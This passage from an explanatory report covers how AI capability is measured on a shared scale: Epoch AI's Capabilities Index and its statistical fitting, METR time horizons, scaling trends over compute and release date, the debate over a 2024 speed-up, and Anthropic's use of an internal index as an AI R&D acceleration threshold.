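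A second weakness is that the method gives each benchmark score the same weight, however many questions the benchmark has. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight in the fit, even though no model had answered any new questions. Fitting individual answers would avoid this, but Ho and colleagues chose overall scores because those are available for many more benchmarks.

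The problem can arise in practice. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath as two benchmarks, one for its first three tiers and one for the fourth, but GPQA Diamond as only one. Whether this gives FrontierMath too much influence depends on whether its two parts test different things.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described it as using nearly 40 benchmarks. By September 2026, *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14, most of them older, use scores that developers reported.

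The formula is the same as in Ho and colleagues' paper, but the fitting method is different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* and the list of benchmarks describe these steps:

1. Rescale each score to allow for guessing and for known faulty questions.
2. Where a model has results at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, keep the best one on each benchmark.
3. Drop any model that doesn't have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%.
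4. Clip the scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%.
5. Estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.
6. Shift and stretch the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The second step favours models with results at many settings. If four settings are equally good, the best of four noisy scores is about one standard error too high on average. On GPQA Diamond, that is roughly 2 points for a model whose true rate is 90%.

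The third step guarantees that every model has some scores in the informative part of the range. It also means that Epoch AI has to keep adding hard benchmarks, because a new model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could not have an ECI.

#### From a best fit to a range of plausible values

Ho and colleagues found a single best value for each parameter. Their error bars show how far one value can move before the fit gets 5% worse, but a 5% worse fit doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The ECI now uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with assumptions about which values are plausible for each parameter and updates them with the data. This produces a large collection of complete solutions, each with its own abilities, difficulties and slopes. The more plausible a solution is, the more often it or something similar appears.

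A model's ECI is its average ability over these solutions, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. An analyst can compare two models by calculating the share of solutions in which one has the higher ability.

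The fit starts with very loose assumptions about abilities and difficulties. For slopes, it estimates a typical value from all the benchmarks together and pulls poorly measured slopes towards it. This should help with a new benchmark on which every model does badly, although the estimated difficulty then relies partly on the assumption that the benchmark resembles the others.

#### Scores that follow a beta distribution

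The fit also needs a rule for how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Ho and colleagues' least-squares method counts a miss of five points equally whether the expected score is 50% or 97%. The ECI uses a beta distribution, a family of curves that lie entirely between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation here is

2s√(μ(1−μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. Each benchmark has its own s. With s at 0.1, a score typically strays by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. A five-point miss is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range and quite surprising near the top.

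The starting assumption for a typical benchmark is also 0.1, which is much larger than the sampling error of most tests. Sampling alone would give an s of 0.036 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 0.1 on a test with only 25 questions. The extra allowance makes sense because models are often unusually good or bad at a particular benchmark for reasons that one ability can't explain.

Giving each benchmark its own s could partly fix the problem of divided benchmarks. If sampling were the only source of error, each half of a divided benchmark would be noisier than the whole, and the two halves together would have about the same weight as before. But a model with a knack for the benchmark will score higher than expected on both halves. The fit treats these scores as two independent pieces of evidence, so the benchmark still counts for too much.

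### What a steep slope means

On the ECI scale, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. (WeirdML asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems.) Epoch AI uses the pair to show how the slope works:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
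| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.77 logits. Dividing that gain by the slope gives the distance in ECI points shown in the last row.

Near the shared difficulty, ARC-AGI separates models better. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would give about seven times as much information about ability as a WeirdML score, because information rises with the square of the slope. This advantage mostly disappears for a model at 162, which would be expected to score 97% on ARC-AGI and 79% on WeirdML. WeirdML's shallower slope keeps it useful for longer as models improve.

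### Current values and how to read them

These are some of the values Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026. The intervals come from refitting the scale to 500 resampled versions of the data, not from the Bayesian method.

| AI model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
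| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |

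Newer models have since passed these. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two by November 2026. A high ECI doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. Hong tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

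The ECI scale's zero is arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful. A difference is easiest to interpret when converted back into expected scores. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162, four points below GPT-6 Astra. With the slopes above, a four-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 2.3 on ARC-AGI and by 1.4 on WeirdML. But in this part of the scale, it raises the expected score by less than 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by about 5 on WeirdML.

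The values for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are fixed, but their abilities are still measured with error, and that error shows up in the other models' intervals. Suppose new data reduced the estimated distance between the two by 10% before rescaling. Epoch AI would still set that distance to 20 points, so a model that had been 12 points above GPT-5 would move to 13.3 points above it, even though its own scores hadn't changed. This is partly why the interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to one of the fixed values, is only 2.3 points wide, while the interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide.

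It also means that overlapping intervals can be misleading. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 just overlap, but part of the uncertainty is about how far the top of the scale stretches, and stretching it more or less would move both scores in the same direction. Their order is therefore probably more certain than the table suggests. The order of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which are less than a point apart, is still very uncertain.

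Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly as it adds new models and benchmarks, even for models whose own scores haven't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, had a value of 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

Over a longer period, the scale has been quite stable. Ho and colleagues published abilities for 17 well-known models, including both of the ECI's anchors, so we can convert their scale to ECI points, at about 24 points per unit. The other 15 models come out within 2.5 points of their September 2026 values. GPT-4, for example, comes out at 125.0 instead of 126.2. Claude Opus 4 changes most, rising from 140.7 to 143.0 and overtaking o3-mini. The two fits share many scores, so their agreement is good evidence that the ECI doesn't depend much on the exact mix of benchmarks and models, but not that it measures the right thing.

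### Difficulty levels set by written rules

All these fits define a benchmark as hard if models do badly on it, and a model as good if it does well on hard benchmarks. These definitions are circular but workable, because the scores constrain both. However, they make the scale depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Another approach is to decide how hard each question is before looking at any AI model's answers.

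ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) does this with written rules. It has 18 scales for different kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from level 0 to level 5 and above, with a description and examples for each level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. The first version used a language model to apply the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a subset of the model's ratings.

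ADeLe measures an AI model's ability on one scale by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success at each level, using only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. The ability is roughly the level at which the model gets half of these questions right. Adding a new model doesn't change other models' results, and two benchmarks can be compared even if no model has been tested on both. An ability of 3 in a field of knowledge also has a concrete meaning, unlike an ECI of 145.

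These scales also have a problem at the upper end. The first version has no questions rated above 5, but the best models now have estimated abilities above 5 on every kind of demand it covers. Those estimates depend on how reliably the models answer questions that are easy for them. The scales also leave out much of what AI agents do, because the questions are text-only and the models answer without outside tools.

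### Using people to set the steps

Levels from different ADeLe scales aren't automatically comparable. Nothing in the rules guarantees that going from level 2 to level 3 in attention is as big a step as going from 2 to 3 in knowledge. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this by defining difficulty through the share of the world's population that could answer a question:

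level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is a base for each kind of demand. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. ADeLe had assumed a base of 10 throughout. Romero and colleagues estimated the bases from school tests, cognitive tests and other questions with known human success rates, and got very different values:

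| Kind of demand | Estimated base | Fall in the share of people who succeed when the level rises by two |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | about 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 290-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26-fold |
| Comprehension | about 1 | almost none |

By these estimates, one level of volume is worth about two levels of knowledge. A base near 1 means the higher levels are barely harder for people than the lower ones. For understanding other minds and social situations, difficulty appeared to fall as the level rose, probably because the higher levels had too few questions.

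The weak point is p, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead asked language models to estimate it. They described the people who had taken the test, gave their success rate, and asked the models to adjust for differences such as age, schooling and language.

They checked the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. The language models estimated the success rate of everyone who took a test from the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the average error was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points. It would have been 6.8 points if the group's own rate had been used as the estimate.

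On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the average error was between 12 and 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted rates, so the language models made the ordering of the questions worse. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker results to TIMSS's more varied content and the differences between countries. The world's population is even more varied, and there is nothing to check the estimates for it against, so the bases are best treated as a first attempt.

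### People as test-takers on the ECI

A simpler way to include people is to enter their scores in the same table as the models' scores. A summer 2026 variant of the ECI does this for nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts. Each group gets an ability on the same scale as the models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Building this single scale required removing eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI puzzles and score near the guessing rate on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. People would probably rank higher against AI models if the eight benchmarks had stayed in, so the position of "human level" on this scale depends partly on which benchmarks were left out.

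## Trends over computing power and time on the transformed scale

Putting many benchmarks on one scale lets researchers track models over years rather than only for the short time a single test stays useful. They usually plot the results against either release date or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute varies by factors of thousands, so its axis is normally logarithmic.

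### Why a straight line becomes an S-curve

Suppose the logit of a score rises in a straight line with log compute:

logit(p) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute and b is the number of logits gained from each tenfold increase. Applying the logistic function to both sides gives p = σ(a + b × log₁₀(C)), so the score follows an S-curve. The table uses b = 0.79, a value from real data described below, and assumes a score of 50% at 10²⁴ operations.

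| Training compute | Logit | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | −1.58 | 17.1% | |
| 10²³ | −0.79 | 31.2% | 14.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 0 | 50.0% | 18.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.79 | 68.8% | 18.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.58 | 82.9% | 14.1 |

In logits, every row adds the same amount. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.27, whatever the starting score. In percentage points, the gains grow over the first three rows and shrink over the last three, so someone who saw only one end of the table could misjudge the returns to extra compute.

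In the 2024 paper *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated benchmark scores over a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Forecasting is hardest before scores reach the steep part of the curve, because many different curves fit the flat beginning.

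In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models instead of training their own. They reduced each model's standard benchmark scores to a few capability measures. Within a family of similar models, these measures rose linearly with log compute, though some families converted compute into capability more efficiently than others. Scores on harder tasks followed an S-curve as the capability measures increased.

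### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict them. On several tasks, scores stayed near the guessing rate over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jump often comes from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. Each row below adds one logit to the accuracy per digit:

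| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct | Logit of whole-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9% | 0.1% | −6.57 |
| 50.0% | 3.1% | −3.43 |
| 73.1% | 20.9% | −1.33 |
| 88.1% | 53.0% | 0.12 |
| 95.3% | 78.4% | 1.29 |

The model improves steadily at single digits, but its whole-answer score seems to rise suddenly after the second row. In logits there is no sudden rise, and the largest gain is the first one. But a test of 100 questions would probably record zero correct answers in the first row, so the transform can reveal early progress only if the test is long enough to detect it. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, or used larger test sets, they found smooth improvement where the original scores had shown a jump.

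This explains many of the reported cases, but the jumps can still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so for some purposes the all-or-nothing score is the right one. There is also evidence that some thresholds don't depend on the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that, even with continuous measures, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level.

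How sudden a rise looks also depends on how far apart the models are in compute. With b = 0.79, going from 10% to 90% takes about 360,000 times as much compute, so the rise looks gradual. With b = 4, it takes about 12 times as much. In that case, if each model in a family uses ten times the compute of the previous one, most of the climb happens between one model and the next.

### What extra compute buys

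Mertens and colleagues obtained the value of 0.79 by fitting a line to the logits of 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The models date from October 2022 to March 2025. The regression controls for release period and developer, so 0.79 is the gain in logits from ten times more compute among models of similar age from the same developer.

This number converts any other advantage into an equivalent amount of compute. Progress shared by the whole field between the first and last release periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute, or 0.69 logits. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. These factors sound more dramatic than the underlying score differences of 0.29 and 1.41 logits. They also leave out some compute, because the estimate covers only a model's own training. If a developer trains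 a small model on text written by a larger one, the estimate excludes the larger model's compute.

For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. From Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. At 0.79 logits per tenfold increase, the predicted gain is 2.9 logits, slightly more than the 2.5 that the best scores gained. However, GPT-4 was stronger than Llama 2 and came out earlier, so the 5,000-fold rise partly reflects which models are in the data and probably overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier.

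In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 5,000 existing results for open models and tested more than 2,000 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve in log compute meant to lie above 98% of the scores. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and at 54% for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

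They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. On four of the six benchmarks it did, and the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for MATH Level 5 moved up, and the one for IFEval moved up less, mainly between the first two periods. On MATH Level 5, the later rise was mostly among models with a lot of compute.

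These tests extended only about three months ahead, so they are a fairly easy check of stability. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's coverage error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A harder check used the newly tested models, released as late as March 2026. The old curves mostly still lay above the best scores, again with MATH Level 5 as the main exception.

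Changes over time are much clearer at a fixed model size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, a gain of 6.2 logits, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 1.8 logits. Not all of this comes from better methods, because a model of the same size can use more compute by training on more text. But the difference between the two benchmarks suggests that recent training methods have helped mathematics far more than general knowledge.

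### Progress per year

Ho and colleagues instead fitted a line to ability against release date, using only the models that were the most capable when released. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points a year on the ECI scale. They estimated the abilities without using dates, so the method does not force the trend to be straight.

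To separate better methods from more compute, they assumed that

ability = k × ln(C) + q

where q stands for the quality of the training methods. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. Three families of LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave an average of 0.168.
2. Subtract k × ln(C) from the ability of each frontier model to get its q. This rose by 0.297 a year.
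3. Convert the rise in q into a saving in compute, e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

By this estimate, reaching a given ability takes about six times less compute each year. The uncertainty is very large because k is in the denominator of an exponent. With the LLaMA 2 models alone, k is 0.20 and the yearly reduction is about fourfold. With LLaMA 3.1, k is 0.12 and the reduction is about twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no reduction) to 50.

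Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold saving equals about 3.5-fold a year, which is well within that range. The two studies differ more on what drives the frontier. In Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods contribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, and compute contributes less than half. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the 5,000-fold rise in compute in Mertens and colleagues' data.

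### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A single straight line may miss a change in slope, so Ho and colleagues also fitted two joined lines and estimated the date of the bend from the data. The best fit put the bend in spring 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This 1.95-fold increase is just below the factor of two they had chosen as the threshold for detecting a speed-up.

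They tested the detector on simulated models and benchmarks. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, and in 54% under the worst conditions. The bend alone is therefore modest evidence of a speed-up. Even if the detector never misses a real one, an alarm at the 38% false-alarm rate raises the probability of a speed-up from 50% to only 72%.

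The timing makes the link between reasoning models and the bend more convincing. Reasoning models began to appear in September 2024, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The estimated bend came a few months too early, but an estimate based on so few models can easily be off by that much.

A rival explanation is that the tests changed. Many newer benchmarks test reasoning, and if their slopes are steep, scores on them will rise quickly even when ability grows at a constant rate. At 13 ECI points a year, models would go from 20% to 80% in about one year on ARC-AGI, but in 2.7 years on WeirdML, which has a much shallower slope. Anyone who judged the pace by how quickly benchmarks saturate would see an acceleration as soon as researchers switched from benchmarks with shallow slopes to ones with steep slopes.

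The index corrects for this only if its slopes are right. Suppose the best models gain 2 logits in a year on a new benchmark whose true slope is 4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so their ability has risen by 0.5 units. If the fit estimates the slope as 2, the estimated gain is 1 unit, and progress looks twice as fast as it was. The slopes of new benchmarks are the least certain, so this kind of error could occur in the same period as the speed-up.

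Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures that share only some of these weaknesses: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two new indices built from individual answers on several mathematics tests and on WeirdML. For each measure, the study fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and checked which best predicted results over the following six months.

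Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described it best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and one straight line predicted it best.

The time horizon is the most useful check on the slopes, because its difficulty scale comes from how long people take to complete tasks rather than from a fit to the models' scores. The mathematics index is a weaker check, since its slopes are estimated from the answers and it shares some tests with the ECI. WeirdML is hard to interpret. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change. It also allows just five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions.

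So the speed-up in mathematics and programming is probably real, and errors in the slopes are unlikely to account for all of it. It is much less clear whether the speed-up extends to other work. Mathematics and programming are well suited to the training methods behind reasoning models because a computer can check the answers.

### METR's time horizons

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks on which it would be expected to succeed half the time. The underlying model is again logistic:

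P = σ(s × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the AI model's horizon and s is the slope. This has the same form as the two-parameter model in item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The main difference is that people's working times set the difficulties, so only the abilities and slopes have to be estimated from the AI models' results.

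Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, which means each doubling of task length lowers its success rate by 0.6 logits. It succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 24 minutes.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

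In METR's original method, each AI model has its own slope. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that one shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. When they dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they found that it did so over most of the range but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

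This could affect the dispute over the speed-up, because horizons would grow unusually fast while the best models were crossing the flat stretch, even if their ability grew at a constant rate. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 was well past the flat stretch by August 2025. Part of the fast growth between those dates may have come from the tasks, but the flat stretch can't explain fast growth since then.

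The human times are also uncertain. About four people typically attempted each task, and for 29% of tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The analysis couldn't rule out a bias that grows with task length, which could arise, for example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

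### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues used METR's results to give their own scale a more concrete meaning. The line they fitted between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, with its R² of 0.85, corresponds to

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-4's ability of 1.60 gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 4. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives 181 minutes, about a third more than METR's figure. Because ability is in the exponent, a small error in ability produces a large error in the horizon. Adding 0.1 to the ability lengthens the horizon by 45%.

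The formula also turns steady growth in ability into exponential growth in hours. Gaining 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The horizon doubles every ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about four months. The two trends are therefore consistent, and which one shows the true pace depends on the choice of axis.

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting date. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put it at 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By May, the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

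Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. After adding much longer tasks, they estimate that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from The Information.

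This lets us test Ho and colleagues' formula on a model that didn't exist when they fitted it. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, or an ability of about 3.32 on their scale. The formula gives a time horizon of 36 hours, which is close to a working week. The agreement is partly built in because the ECI now includes METR's horizons, but they are only one of its dozens of benchmarks.

A horizon of a week on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do a week of any kind of work. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from the ECI with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.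 Differences in how the companies define a task could explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it. The growth rate may also differ, as Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

### A forecast of a plateau

Exponential growth and the start of an S-curve look much the same, so the horizons might be about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani made this case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

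Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But they fitted it to minimise that error, which depends mostly on the few longest horizons, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

Later results contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes two months after that point, so the fitted maximum can't be much above four and a half hours. A horizon of a working week is far beyond that, even allowing for the change of tasks.

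They also proposed a model in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Growth can then look exponential for years, because a new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. The model stayed close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and predicted a plateau afterwards. The reasoning curve had passed its midpoint by then, so further progress in reasoning could at most have doubled the horizon. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached about 7 hours by July, which suggests a ceiling near 14 hours. The later results are also well above that ceiling.

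Ge and colleagues did not present either curve as a firm forecast, and they said that a new breakthrough could prolong the growth. They are right that a good exponential fit doesn't rule out a plateau, but the same data can't show where a plateau would be. METR rejects S-curves because small changes in the early data can produce very different maximum values.

### How Anthropic uses its own index

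Changes in the pace of progress matter to AI developers because a speedup could be a sign that AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic watches for this with an internal version of the ECI. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and covers about 300 models. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so its values are not comparable with those of the public ECI.

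Anthropic fits two joined lines to the index over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one, much as Ho and colleagues did. It also checks how far a new model lies from the existing trend. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight previous frontier models, which had gained about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

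Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 uses a ratio of this kind as a threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic crosses the threshold if capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. The company has said that it may cross the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

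The evidence for that comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its finding: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup. The interval for this ratio is about 1.3 to 3, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

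The comparison period began around the time of the 2024 speed-up. Doubling Ho and colleagues' later slope would give about 33 ECI points a year, far more than the public data show. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best public ECI rose 12.5 points in ten months, or 15 a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months also corresponds to about 15 points a year.

Several things could explain why these figures differ. Anthropic's index may include unreleased models, the fastest progress may have come after June, one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, or the ratio may be too high. A ratio of slopes also compares points earned at different levels of the scale, so it measures a change of pace only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down.

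## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in capability

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so a jump from 140 to 150 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 100 to 110. A steeper trend therefore means faster progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the ECI.

The argument for equal units has three premises:

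1. A model's score on a benchmark depends only on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope.
2. The curve that turns this quantity into a score has the same known shape on every benchmark.
3. The log-odds of success are what we mean by capability.

If all three are true, a 10-point step on the scale adds the same number of logits to a given benchmark's score wherever the step starts (2.1 on ARC-AGI and 0.8 on WeirdML, given their slopes), and equal gains in logits are equal gains in capability.

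### Differences and ratios

Whether ability and difficulty combine as a difference is partly a matter of notation. Take the Rasch formula σ(θ − b), with ability θ and difficulty b, and define strength as A = e^θ and hardness as D = e^b. Then

σ(θ − b) = A/(A + D)

which depends only on the ratio of strength to hardness. Both formulas predict the same score for every model on every item, so no test result can favour one over the other.

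| Ability θ | Strength A | Success on an item with b = 0 (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |

If a line of models gains one logit a year, its ability grows linearly and its strength grows exponentially. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, that strength even has a true zero. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent.

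Benchmarks have different slopes, with an ECI point corresponding to more logits on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, so in effect each benchmark measures ability in its own unit. The relative sizes of the gaps between models should still agree across benchmarks. If model B is halfway between A and C in logits on one benchmark, it should be halfway on every other benchmark too, apart from noise.

### When every benchmark can have its own curve

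The proportions agree only if all benchmarks share one curve, apart from shifts and stretches. If that curve is logistic, then on each benchmark a rise from 27% to 50% must take the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis doubts that this holds. The doubt is reasonable, because a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a flat stretch in the middle of its curve, even if every question follows the Rasch model exactly.

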